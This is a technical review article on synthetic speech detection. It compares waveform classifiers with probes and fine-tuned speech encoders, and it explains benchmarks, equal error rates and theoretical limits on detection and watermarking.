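# Can model internals detect synthetic voices better than output-level classifiers?

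## How synthetic speech is made and how detectors read it

Synthetic speech detection, also known as audio deepfake detection, is the task of deciding whether the speech in a recording came from a person or a machine. It grew out of speaker verification, which banks and phones use to check a person's identity by voice. Early verification systems accepted synthetic voices that sound poor by today's standards, so researchers began to build countermeasures to protect them. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, traces how the same kind of classifier came to be used to warn human listeners as well, who can no longer always hear the difference. Benchmarks label recordings of real people speaking "bona fide" and synthetic speech, which comes from text-to-speech or voice conversion, "spoofed".

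A waveform classifier is a neural network that learns its whole task, from raw sound to a single real-or-fake score, on labelled recordings. Other detectors start from an encoder, a large speech model trained for another purpose, such as filling in hidden stretches of speech. As the encoder processes a recording, each of its layers computes a sequence of vectors, called internal representations, which the detector classifies instead of the sound. In practice, the better approach is the one that stays more accurate when the generator, the speaker or the phone line differs from anything in the training data.

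### How machines produce a voice

Text-to-speech turns written text into sound, usually in stages. A front end rewrites the text to be closer to speech, so "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts how the speech should sound over time, often as a mel spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. A waveform generator turns that prediction into audio. Many current systems can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech given as a prompt, with no retraining. King describes how each stage leaves its own kind of trace. The front end gets words wrong or mispronounces them ("Polish" comes out as "polish"). The acoustic model's faults are subtler, such as an accent that drifts within one sentence, or two renderings of a text that are too similar for a human speaker to have produced both. Older acoustic models averaged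 over the many ways of saying a sentence, which flattened the intonation and muffled the sound. Generative models produce one version instead, and those that work like language models sometimes stop before the text ends or continue past it.

Voice conversion takes speech from a source speaker and regenerates it in the voice of a target speaker. An encoder extracts what the source speaker said, and a decoder produces it again using a description of the target's voice, usually a single vector. Much of the human delivery survives, because many systems copy the timing of each sound and only shift the pitch into the target's range. A detector that relied on unnatural rhythm would therefore have little evidence to use. More likely traces are articulation errors, where the encoder encoded a sound incorrectly, and remnants of the source speaker's identity, which King calls leakage. The encoder may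 be a self-supervised speech model such as HuBERT, which detection researchers also use.

In many systems of both kinds, the last step is a neural vocoder, such as HiFi-GAN or BigVGAN, which converts the spectrogram to a waveform. Developers train it on natural recordings. A good vocoder turns the spectrogram of a real recording into a copy that an untrained listener cannot tell from the original. But a spectrogram predicted by an acoustic model deviates from any natural one, and the resulting errors spread over the entire signal, whereas a front-end error would affect only a word or two. King concludes that every synthetic waveform carries such artefacts, audible or not, and that current detectors rely on them too heavily. These artefacts are specific to a vocoder, so they do not help detectors recognise speech from a new one.

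Neural audio codecs have begun to replace the spectrogram in speech synthesis. Engineers designed them to compress audio. An encoder turns each short slice of sound into a handful of codes from fixed lists, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound. A typical codec describes each slice with 8 to 12 codes that run from coarse to fine, each correcting the error left by the previous ones. Speech then becomes a sequence of symbols, like text, which a language model can generate one at a time, as Microsoft's voice-cloning system VALL-E does. The decoder also leaves traces in the audio. King cites a detector whose fake training examples were natural speech passed through codecs. It performed well on an unseen text-to-speech system built on a codec, so it must have detected the codec rather than a flaw in the speech. This cue may stop working if internet calls and online video adopt neural codecs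 for ordinary compression, because bona fide speech will then carry the same traces.

### One recording, three detectors

*AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier of the same name that takes only the raw waveform as input, about four seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, or 64,600 numbers. A bank of 70 filters first splits the sound by frequency, and six convolutional blocks turn the result into a grid of features, with frequency along one axis and time along the other. Both parts come from RawNet2, an older waveform classifier. AASIST then builds two graphs from the grid, one with nodes for frequency regions and one with nodes for stretches of time. An attention mechanism weighs each pair of nodes by relevance, and a pooling step drops the low-scoring nodes. Further layers join the two graphs, so the network can combine evidence from a frequency band with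 evidence from a particular moment. A final layer gives two outputs, one for bona fide speech and one for spoofed speech. The network has 297,000 parameters (85,000 in a light version), trained only on labelled real and fake speech.

With a probe, the same 64,600 numbers first pass through a frozen encoder. XLS-R, the most common encoder in this literature, belongs to the wav2vec 2.0 family and has 24 transformer layers. It was trained on speech in 128 languages to pick out masked parts of the input from among distractors. Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* that this training used only bona fide speech. A convolutional stage condenses each 20 milliseconds of sound into one vector, which gives 201 vectors for the recording. Each of the 24 layers then recomputes all 201 vectors, with 1,024 values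 in each, producing close to five million numbers for four seconds of speech.

The probe uses very little of this. It takes one layer, averages that layer's 201 vectors into a single vector $\bar{h}$, and computes a score

$$s = w \cdot \bar{h} + b.$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, a total of 1,025 parameters, or 2,050 if the probe has a separate output for each class. The encoder is "frozen", meaning that its original weights don't change. *Spooftral* (Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot, 2026) uses this method of averaging followed by one trained linear layer. The probe is small and can only draw a flat boundary, so if it succeeds, the encoder's representations of real and fake speech must already be nearly separable by one. However, averaging discards the order of events in the recording.

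Freezing the encoder does not limit the size of the classifier on top, and many detectors with frozen encoders use much larger classifiers. *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Ali, Adupa and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned weighted mixture of all layers, projected down to 256 values. For an encoder as wide as XLS-R, that projection alone has about 262,000 weights, nearly as many as the whole of AASIST. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026) trains 1.34 million parameters on top of four selected layers. The choice of layer matters because, according to the paper's summary of earlier work, early layers hold mostly acoustic detail, middle layers hold speech sounds and prosody, and late layers hold linguistic content.

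Fine-tuning also retrains the encoder. Tak and colleagues replaced AASIST's filter bank with XLS-R. The recording again becomes 201 vectors of 1,024 values. A trained layer reduces each vector to 128 values, and the rest of AASIST treats the result as a time-frequency grid, although the former frequency axis now holds 128 learned features. The graphs end up with 21 and 33 nodes, and two outputs follow as before. During training, the error signal travels back through the graphs and all 24 layers of the encoder. Tak and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, a hundredth of the rate they used without the encoder, to keep such a large model from over-fitting.

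The number of parameters involved in full fine-tuning depends on the encoder. Ali and colleagues list XLS-R at a rounded 300 million and HuBERT Large, which has the same number and type of layers, at 316.61 million, so about 316 million is a reasonable estimate. That is about a thousand times as many parameters as AASIST has and about 300,000 times as many as the smallest linear probe. The labelled training set in that experiment had only 25,380 recordings.

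This design reads internal representations, since its classifier receives only what a pretrained encoder produces. But the whole system learns end to end on real and fake speech, as a waveform classifier does, and this training changes the encoder's representations. A good result for a fine-tuned encoder is therefore evidence that pretraining helps, but much weaker evidence that an untouched model's internals already contain what a detector needs. As a compromise, some systems train small add-on matrices inside an otherwise frozen encoder, as Weizman and colleagues do in a later stage of their work.

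In a results table, "AASIST" may refer to the small waveform classifier or to a system a thousand times its size. *SpAArSIST* (2026) describes AASIST as a back end on top of a pretrained encoder, and many recent papers use the name in that sense. The parameter count is the quickest way to tell the two apart.

### Four meanings of "model internals"

Every neural detector has internals, and every detector described above outputs a single score, so the distinction between "internals" and "outputs" needs to be defined. People use "internals" to mean at least four different things.

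Most of the evidence concerns independent encoders, which are speech models that process a recording but had no part in making it. XLS-R, WavLM (a similar model from Microsoft) and Whisper (OpenAI's speech recogniser) are all used this way. Anyone with the audio file can run one, no matter who made the fake.

Researchers can also inspect the detector's own layers, for example to see which frequency bands or moments AASIST weighs most. King reports that such inspection showed some countermeasures relying on the parts of a recording where nobody is speaking. This helps diagnose an existing detector but provides little evidence about whether an encoder would do better.

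An audio-language model passes audio through an encoder into a language model and answers questions about it in text. Weizman and colleagues study Voxtral, an open model with a Whisper-based encoder, and ask it "Is this speech spoof or bonafide?" A researcher can use the text answer or train a probe on the hidden states, either just after the encoder or after the language model's layers. The text answer is hard to score because a model not trained for this task may use "fake", "spoof" or "synthetic" for the same verdict. More importantly, the hidden states might separate real from fake speech even when the answer is wrong.

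The last internals to consider are the codes, speaker vector and random numbers the generator used to make the audio. A company that runs a cloning service has access to these, and could also watermark the audio while generating it. The person who answers the phone has only the sound, but a defender can still use a generator's parts. King suggests passing a suspect recording through a public codec and checking whether the resulting codes follow an unusual pattern. The codec would then serve as an independent encoder for a recording that may have come from a different system.

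### How to read an equal error rate

A detector gives each recording a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that divides "real" from "fake". A threshold that catches more fakes also flags more real recordings. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real recordings flagged. For example, if a detector flags 50 of 1,000 real recordings and misses 50 of 1,000 fakes at the same threshold, its EER is 5%. A perfect detector has an EER of zero, and a coin toss has 50%. A detector with an EER above 50% would do better with its answers reversed.

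The EER is based on the share of real recordings flagged and the share of fakes missed, so the mix of real and fake recordings in a test does not affect it. The 2021 "deepfake" test set from ASVspoof, the field's main competition, has 14,869 real recordings and 519,059 fakes. At an EER of 5%, a detector would flag about 740 of the real recordings and miss about 26,000 of the fakes. A bank cannot work out from the EER alone how many of its alarms will be false, because that also depends on how rare fakes are among its calls.

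The measure also flatters detectors in one respect: it picks the threshold with hindsight. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024), in *MLAAD*, object that a practitioner without labelled data cannot know where that threshold lies, and they report plain accuracy instead. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, moved the challenge's main ranking from EER to a weighted cost,

$$\mathrm{DCF} = \beta \, P_{\text{miss}} + P_{\text{fa}},$$

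where $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of real recordings rejected and $P_{\text{fa}}$ is the share of fakes accepted. (Readers who go to the ASVspoof papers should note that "miss" there refers to the real speaker.) The weight $\beta$ is about 1.9. It follows from two assumptions, that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a real speaker. Their ranking still uses the best threshold in hindsight, with a fixed-threshold version alongside it. Most papers go on reporting EER, so it remains the common currency for comparing detectors.

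### The test sets

Much of the evidence comes from six test sets. In their names, DF stands for "deepfake" and LA stands for "logical access", which means the attacker feeds the audio straight into the system without playing it through a loudspeaker.

| Test set | Size | Origin | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 121,461 recordings; the evaluation part has 7,355 real and 63,882 fake | Studio recordings from the VCTK corpus; 19 generation systems | Mostly unseen generators, in clean sound close to the training data |
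| ASVspoof 2021 LA | 14,816 real, 133,360 fake | VCTK material sent through telephone codecs | Whether detection survives a phone line |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 14,869 real, 519,059 fake | VCTK and voice-conversion challenge material in MP3 and similar formats; over 100 systems | Media compression and a far wider range of generators |
| ASVspoof 5 | Evaluation part has 138,688 real and 542,086 fake | English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, with varied speakers and devices; 16 attacks in the evaluation part | Fakes tuned to fool detectors, adversarial filters, ordinary and neural codecs |
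| In-the-Wild | 31,779 clips; 20.7 hours real, 17.2 hours fake | Online audio of 58 politicians and celebrities | Fakes from unknown generators, outside the laboratory |
| MLAAD, version 11 | About 534,000 clips, 1,153.6 hours, all fake | 205 text-to-speech models in 54 languages | Breadth of generators and languages |

Beheshti and colleagues define a domain as the combination of attack algorithms, recording conditions and speakers behind a dataset. An in-domain test uses the same domain as the training data, and a cross-domain test uses a different one. ASVspoof 2019 LA, which most detectors train on, blurs this distinction because 11 of the 13 attacks in its evaluation part use algorithms absent from the training part. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller, Czempin and colleagues, 2022) still treats the evaluation part as in-domain because all its speech derives from the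 same studio corpus. For contrast, Müller and colleagues built In-the-Wild by cutting up 219 publicly available video and audio files openly labelled as deepfakes, then looking for genuine clips of the same people in a similar style. The absurd content ("Donald Trump reads Star Wars") made the fakes easy to confirm. However, these fakes date from 2022 or earlier and were mostly made to amuse, and a fraudster would choose different material.

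In the 2019 and 2021 editions of ASVspoof, real recordings tend to begin and end with longer silences than fake ones, as King notes, so a detector can score well partly by measuring silence. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed the silence from the ends of the evaluation recordings.

Two features of ASVspoof 5 favour encoders when they are compared with waveform classifiers. First, Wang and colleagues let contributors test their cloned voices against stand-in detectors and tune their systems in response. The stand-ins they name are AASIST, RawNet2 and a network that works on classical spectral features. None of them uses a pretrained encoder, so the attackers practised only against detectors without one. Second, the real speech comes from Multilingual LibriSpeech, which is also part of XLS-R's training data, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may have already processed some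 of the test speech. They reply that XLS-R also does well on other test sets, which is evidence that the encoder works well in general but does not correct its score on this one. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) adds that crowdsourcing makes the labels and the provenance of the recordings less certain, and that partly undisclosed attack methods make results harder to reproduce.

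MLAAD has grown since its first version, which was released in January 2024 and covered 21 text-to-speech models and 22 languages. Version 11, from September 2026, covers 205 models and 54 languages, so two papers that report results on "MLAAD" may have tested on very different collections. MLAAD contains only fake speech, so anyone computing an EER must add real speech from elsewhere. Müller and colleagues use M-AILABS, a corpus of audiobooks, speeches and interviews that also supplied the texts the fake voices read. M-AILABS covers only eight languages. For the other 46, real speech must come from another collection, and a detector could then score well by recognizing which collection a clip came from instead of whether the speech is fake.

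## What theory says about reading internal representations

A linear probe works from about a thousand averaged numbers that the encoder computed from a recording, while a waveform classifier receives the full recording. According to theory, the encoder can't add evidence that the recording lacks. The probe could still do better if the encoder makes the existing evidence easier to learn from.

### Why an encoder cannot add evidence

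Let $X$ be the waveform, $Y$ the label (real or fake) and $f(X)$ the encoder's representation. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much the waveform reduces uncertainty about the label. The data-processing inequality states that, for any function $f$,

$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X).$$

A detector that applies a probe to an encoder's output maps a waveform to a score. The best possible function from waveforms to scores must therefore do at least as well as the best detector of this kind.

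In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, a text encoder. They proved that BERT's representations of a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, assuming that no two inputs share a representation. The averaged vector in a linear speech probe cannot meet that assumption. Four seconds of 16-bit audio take up about a million bits, while 1,024 values of 32 bits each take up about 33,000, so many different recordings must share a vector. Averaging may discard some of the evidence that a voice is fake.

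XLS-R was trained on far more speech than AASIST. What it learned is stored in weights that are the same for every recording, so it is general information about speech that an ideal classifier would already have. Any advantage XLS-R has must therefore come from the ways real classifiers fall short of the ideal, above all their limited supply of labelled recordings.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that depends on the classifier. For a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted classifiers, such as all linear ones, the usable information is

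$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that the family can reach with $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it doesn't, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds the same information as the plain text for anyone with unlimited computing power, while an ordinary language program can predict far more from the plain text.

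Raw audio poses a similar problem for a linear classifier. Multiplying every sample by −1 leaves a recording sounding the same but turns $w \cdot x$ into $-w \cdot x$. If both versions are equally common, the average linear score is the same for real and fake speech. Nonlinear layers remove this obstacle. AASIST's nonlinear layers must be trained entirely on labelled recordings, whereas a frozen encoder's layers are already trained. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) extends the point to learners with a fixed number of examples, for which either the raw input or the processed version may be more informative. An encoder can therefore help, but no theorem guarantees an improvement.

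### What pretraining can do when the data changes

Most of the hope for encoders concerns cross-domain tests. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the standard bound for this situation. For a classifier $h$ from a family $\mathcal H$, trained on a source domain $S$ and used on a target domain $T$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal H \Delta \mathcal H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

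The first term is the error on the source domain. The second, half the divergence $d$, is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on source recordings and how often they disagree on target recordings. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$, the classifier for which that sum is lowest.

The bound follows from three facts. On target recordings, $h$ errs only where $h^*$ errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most $\tfrac12 d$. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates.

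Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper, measured such terms for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three representations of the text:

| Representation | Training loss | Distance between domains (maximum 2) | Error on biomedical text |
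|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations learned from unlabelled text in both domains | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random combinations hid the difference between the two kinds of text, as a useful representation must, but they also hid the difference between nouns and verbs, which such a representation must keep.

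An encoder might do this for speech. XLS-R's pretraining covered many languages and speakers, so its vectors may vary less with the speaker or microphone than raw features do. A small classifier also helps reduce the divergence term, since a smaller family contains fewer pairs of classifiers that could disagree. But that family may contain no classifier that works on both domains, which raises $\lambda$. *Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection via Information Bottleneck Enhanced Adversarial Alignment* (2025) distinguishes new speakers, which change the inputs, from new generators, which can make the detector's learned rule wrong. $\lambda$ may then be large, and pretraining on real speech alone does not directly address that. The best representation in the table, by contrast, came from unlabelled text in both domains.

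Making the domains look too alike can also cause errors. Suppose that half of the training recordings are fake but only one call in a thousand is, and that a representation makes the two collections statistically identical. Any classifier using that representation will flag the same share of both, so its error rates on the two collections must add up to at least 49.9%.

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, doubt that detectors can benefit from shared structure in this way. They argue that speech recognition can rely on features of human speech that persist across conditions, but a detector relies on small residual differences between real and synthetic speech, which vary with the device, codec, language and generator. Ten settings for each of the eight factors they list would give 100 million combinations. That number matters less if evidence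 learned under one condition carries over to others. The bound does not determine whether an encoder's representations allow this, so it has to be tested empirically.

The bound also does not give useful numbers. The version in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* includes a penalty for learning from a finite sample. For a linear probe with 1,025 parameters and the 25,380 training recordings of ASVspoof 2019 LA, that penalty alone is about 0.89 at 95% confidence, on a scale where 1 means every answer is wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection*, observe that researchers in this field usually assess generalisation by error rates, without a theoretical framework. They propose a model's "sharpness", a measure of its sensitivity, as an indicator of generalisation. Sharpness rose in unseen conditions and correlated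 with generalisation in most of their test settings.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give a more specific argument for leaving the encoder frozen. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, they compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on ten image datasets. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probes on familiar data (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on shifted data (59% against 66%). They proved that the same trade-off arises in a two-layer linear network. Fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that the training data covers. The final layer adapts to the changed features and becomes less accurate on new inputs whose features stayed the same. In their analysis, neither a very small learning rate nor early stopping prevents this.

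The result requires good pretrained features and a large shift. With weaker features, or a test set close to the training data, fine-tuning could be more accurate both in and out of distribution. Kumar and colleagues suggest that good features can come from pretraining that covers inputs from both domains, but XLS-R's pretraining covers only the real speech. They also found that training the linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model beat both methods on average.

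### The ceiling that every detector shares

Even unlimited training data would not guarantee a perfect detector, because some waveforms could come from either a person or a machine. The total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. TV is 0 if real and generated speech have the same distribution, and 1 if no waveform could come from both.

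Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, use TV to limit the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. For any detector,

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

At any threshold, the share of fakes caught is at most the share of real items flagged plus TV, and it cannot exceed 1. The formula gives the area under this upper limit when it is plotted against the share of real items flagged. The same limit implies that the equal error rate is at least $(1-\text{TV})/2$.

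| | TV = 0.9 | TV = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible AUROC | 0.995 | 0.755 |
| Lowest possible EER | 5% | 35% |
| Most fakes caught when flagging 1% of real recordings | 91% | 31% |

A bank using a detector with an AUROC of 0.995 would still miss at least 9% of fake calls if it tolerated false alarms on 1% of genuine ones.

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but their theorem holds for any two distributions because the proof uses nothing specific to words. For speech, the two distributions could be genuine calls from one customer and clones of that customer's voice. Applying the same processing to both cannot increase TV, so the ceiling on detection stays the same or falls when real and fake speech pass through the same phone line or encoder.

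Total variation distance (TV) is very hard to estimate from samples of data this complex, but any working detector gives a lower bound. Ignoring sampling error, an equal error rate (EER) of 5% on a test set implies a TV of at least 0.9 between its real and fake recordings. That figure reflects every difference between the two groups, including accidental ones such as the length of silences. Berisha and colleagues argue that overlap between real and synthetic speech sets a minimum error rate above zero for any detector. Their main example is a detector that uses XLS-R's representations, so using an encoder does not remove this limit. However, that detector's errors do not show what the minimum is, because a detector can also miss evidence that is present in the recording.

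More speech can raise the best accuracy a detector could achieve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the TV between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples from the same source grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows roughly as $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the value for a single sample. In one of the paper's text experiments, judging two passages together instead of one raised the AUROC from 73% to 97%. For speech, if a detector correctly classified 65% of real clips and 65% of synthetic clips, the best balanced result that a TV of 0.3 allows, a majority vote over 25 independent clips from the same source would be wrong only about 6% of the time.

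Clips from a single call are not independent, though, because they share a speaker, a microphone and, if fake, a generator. Chakraborty and colleagues find that dependent samples add less, so more of them are needed. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that these results also describe a detector that knows both distributions exactly. A real detector has to learn them from examples.

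### Information that only the provider has

The data-processing argument applies to anyone who has only the recording. A company that runs a voice generator can also have a secret key $K$ or a log of what the generator produced, and $I(Y; X, K)$ can be larger than $I(Y; X)$. An independent encoder such as XLS-R has no access to the key or the log.

Watermarking uses such a key. In one text scheme that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, a pseudo-random rule sorts the possible next words into "green" and "red" lists, and the generator favours green ones. Someone who knows the rule can count the green words. A speech generator could favour certain codec codes in a similar way. Watermarking can push TV close to 1, because people do not produce the pattern by chance. The alternative is to store all the generator's output and search it for a match. This needs no hidden pattern but creates a privacy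 problem for customers.

Neither method covers generators whose makers do not cooperate. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the watermarking step, and no company holds a log of the output. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a recording is real. Attackers can also damage a watermark. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased watermarked text with another model, the detection rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false positive rate. They also learned enough about a hidden watermark to add it to human-written text. A speech watermark would face similar attacks, as well as ordinary phone compression.

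### What a successful probe proves

If a probe separates real from fake speech, a classifier of that size can recover the label from the representation on that dataset. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews why stronger conclusions often fail. Even an encoder with random weights gives a probe a good deal of usable information, so a high score is little evidence about pretraining without a comparison to the same probe on a randomised encoder.

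A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe itself has learned rather than what the representation encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word type a random label and training a second probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising. The difference between the accuracy on the real task and on this control task, called selectivity, tends to be high for linear probes and lower for larger ones. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is a legitimate part of learning a task, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information present. Their objection is reasonable if the goal is to measure information, but it is less relevant to a detector that has to work on new voices, since the memorised speakers will not appear again.

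Belinkov notes that a control that gives each word type a random label is hard to extend to properties of whole sentences, and "real or fake" is a property of a whole recording. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes a language model's internal states to predict which ones lead to a correct answer, uses controls that could be adapted. One gives all states from the same position a single random label, so a probe can predict the label only by recognising where a state came from. Another shuffles the true labels within each position. For speech, an experimenter could give one random label to each speaker or source corpus, and separately shuffle "real" and "fake" within each corpus. A detector that barely beats the first control may have learned to recognise the corpus.

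Decoding a property from a model's representations does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov describes experiments that removed a property from a language model's representations and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop. A fraud detector built on a probe can still work if the model doesn't use the property, because the probe only needs the evidence to be present in the representations. The distinction matters for an audio-language model because its text answer depends on how the model uses its representations.

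Small probes can also fail badly on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious requests from the internal states of language models. One scored 99.6% on data like its training set, but 29.5% and 34.2% on two other collections of harmful requests. The paper suggests that such probes learn surface patterns in the wording. A speech probe could similarly learn patterns in silence or recording quality, and a high score on data like its training set would not reveal this.

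## Results on shared benchmarks and in matched comparisons

Researchers have compared detectors mainly through ASVspoof, a series of contests that began in 2015. The organisers supply training data, and entrants submit scores for unlabelled recordings. Waveform classifiers had the best published single-system results on the 2019 data, and since 2022 most leading systems have used an encoder. Error rates fell substantially in those years, but training sets, model sizes and data augmentation (adding noise, compression and similar changes to the training recordings) also changed. A few experiments that held most of these factors fixed therefore provide better evidence about encoders.

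### RawNet2 and AASIST step by step

In *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) adapted a speaker-verification network to detect fakes. They suspected that hand-designed spectral features match the faults of known generators too closely to catch fakes from new ones. RawNet2 instead takes 64,000 raw audio samples, about four seconds of sound. Its first layer has 128 filters, each spanning 129 samples (8 milliseconds) and passing one range of frequencies. In other versions of the network, training adjusts the edges of each range. Tak and colleagues kept these edges fixed because adjustable filters overfitted to the training data, which contained fakes from only six generators.

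Pooling then keeps the largest of every three consecutive values in each channel, which leaves 21,290 time steps. Six residual blocks follow, each of which applies two convolutions, adds the result to the block's input and pools by three again. After all six, 29 steps remain, with 512 values each. After each block, the network also rescales each channel by a weight it computes. A gated recurrent unit, which processes a sequence one step at a time while updating a running summary, condenses the 29 steps into 1,024 values. Two more layers turn these into one output for real speech and one for fake.

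RawNet2 did worse overall on the 2019 evaluation data than a much simpler statistical model of hand-designed spectral features. One RawNet2 variant had an EER of 4.66%, against 3.50% for the simpler model. RawNet2 did better on A17, the voice-conversion attack hardest for most of the leading contest entries, lowering the contest's cost measure from 0.35 to 0.18. Combining the two classifiers lowered the overall EER to 1.12%, so each must have picked up evidence that the other missed.

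AASIST keeps RawNet2's filters and residual blocks but replaces the recurrent unit with frequency and time graphs. Jung and colleagues gave the joined graph separate attention weights for pairs of frequency nodes, pairs of time nodes and mixed pairs, because the two types of node describe different things. An extra "stack" node collects information from all the others and sends none back. Two copies of this stage run in parallel, and the network keeps the larger of their values at each position, which lets the copies specialise in different artefacts. The final layer receives five vectors: the maximum and average over the frequency nodes, the maximum and average over the time nodes, and the stack node.

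AASIST's EER on the 2019 evaluation set averaged 1.13% over three training runs, with 0.83% in the best run. Without the separate attention weights, the average rose to 1.44%. A difference of this size could be due to chance, because the EER of AASIST's predecessor varied between 1.19% and 2.06% when only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights, was changed.

### The move to encoders

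The 2021 contest added phone codecs and media compression and was the first edition without matching training data, according to the organisers' overview, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021). The best baseline for the phone-line task had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.55% on the development data and 9.26% on the evaluation recordings.

In 2022, Tak and colleagues replaced AASIST's filter bank with a fine-tuned XLS-R, trained both versions on the same labelled recordings from ASVspoof 2019 LA, and tested them on the 2021 data. These are their average EERs over three runs:

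| Version | 2021 LA, AASIST's own filters | 2021 LA, XLS-R | 2021 DF, AASIST's own filters | 2021 DF, XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.95% | 6.46% | 22.11% | 9.48% |
| With attention-based pooling | 11.61% | 6.15% | 25.08% | 7.70% |
| With that pooling and augmentation | 7.87% | 1.00% | 25.38% | 3.69% |

The best single runs with XLS-R reached 0.82% and 2.85%, the lowest published figures at the time. XLS-R improved the results in every row, and augmentation helped far more with XLS-R than without it. A much simpler classifier on the same encoder reached 1.19% and 4.38%, so most of the gain did not depend on AASIST's graphs.

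Two details weaken the result a little. Tak and colleagues chose the type of augmentation to suit each test set, which is hard to do for unknown recordings. With the phone-line settings, the XLS-R version's average error rate on the DF set was 7.32%, about twice its rate with the settings chosen for that set, though AASIST's was 20.50%. In the basic version, XLS-R also did worse than AASIST on one of the seven phone-line conditions (19.09% against 15.64%).

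ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, had a closed condition, in which entrants could use only the supplied training data, and an open condition, which also allowed outside data and pretrained speech models. Wang and colleagues' baselines, RawNet2 and AASIST, had EERs of 36.04% and 29.12%. The best closed entry, from a team identified only as T32, reached 8.61%, and the best open entry, from T45, reached 2.59%.

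Eleven teams with published codes entered both conditions. Nine of them used a pretrained model in the open condition, and all nine had lower EERs there, by 10 to 23 percentage points. The other two used no pretrained model and had the same EER in both. Many entries combined several detectors, which usually lowers the error rate, but that cannot account for the whole difference, because team T19 entered a single system in each condition and its EER still fell from 24.59% to 6.06%.

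Outside data might explain some of these gains. Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024), in *ASASVIcomtech*, describe a closed entry with "no noteworthy results" and a very competitive open one. The open entry used pretrained encoders, augmented data from earlier contests, extra vocoders and an ensemble, so its score cannot be credited to the encoders alone. The contest has one advantage over later tests on the same data, because its rules barred models whose pretraining data overlapped with the evaluation data, which should have excluded XLS-R.

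The open results also show the problem with choosing a threshold in hindsight. T45's winning system scored 1.0 on the contest's fixed-threshold cost, the same as a system that accepts every fake. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, a different scale from the one the threshold was set for. T27, which came third with an EER of 3.42%, had a fixed-threshold cost of only 0.14.

### What a leaderboard position reflects

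These contest scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that tests detectors on 14 existing test sets. It ranks them by pooled EER, calculated by applying a single threshold to the combined scores from all the sets. A detector whose scores shift from one set to another tends to do badly on this measure even if it separates real from fake speech within each set.

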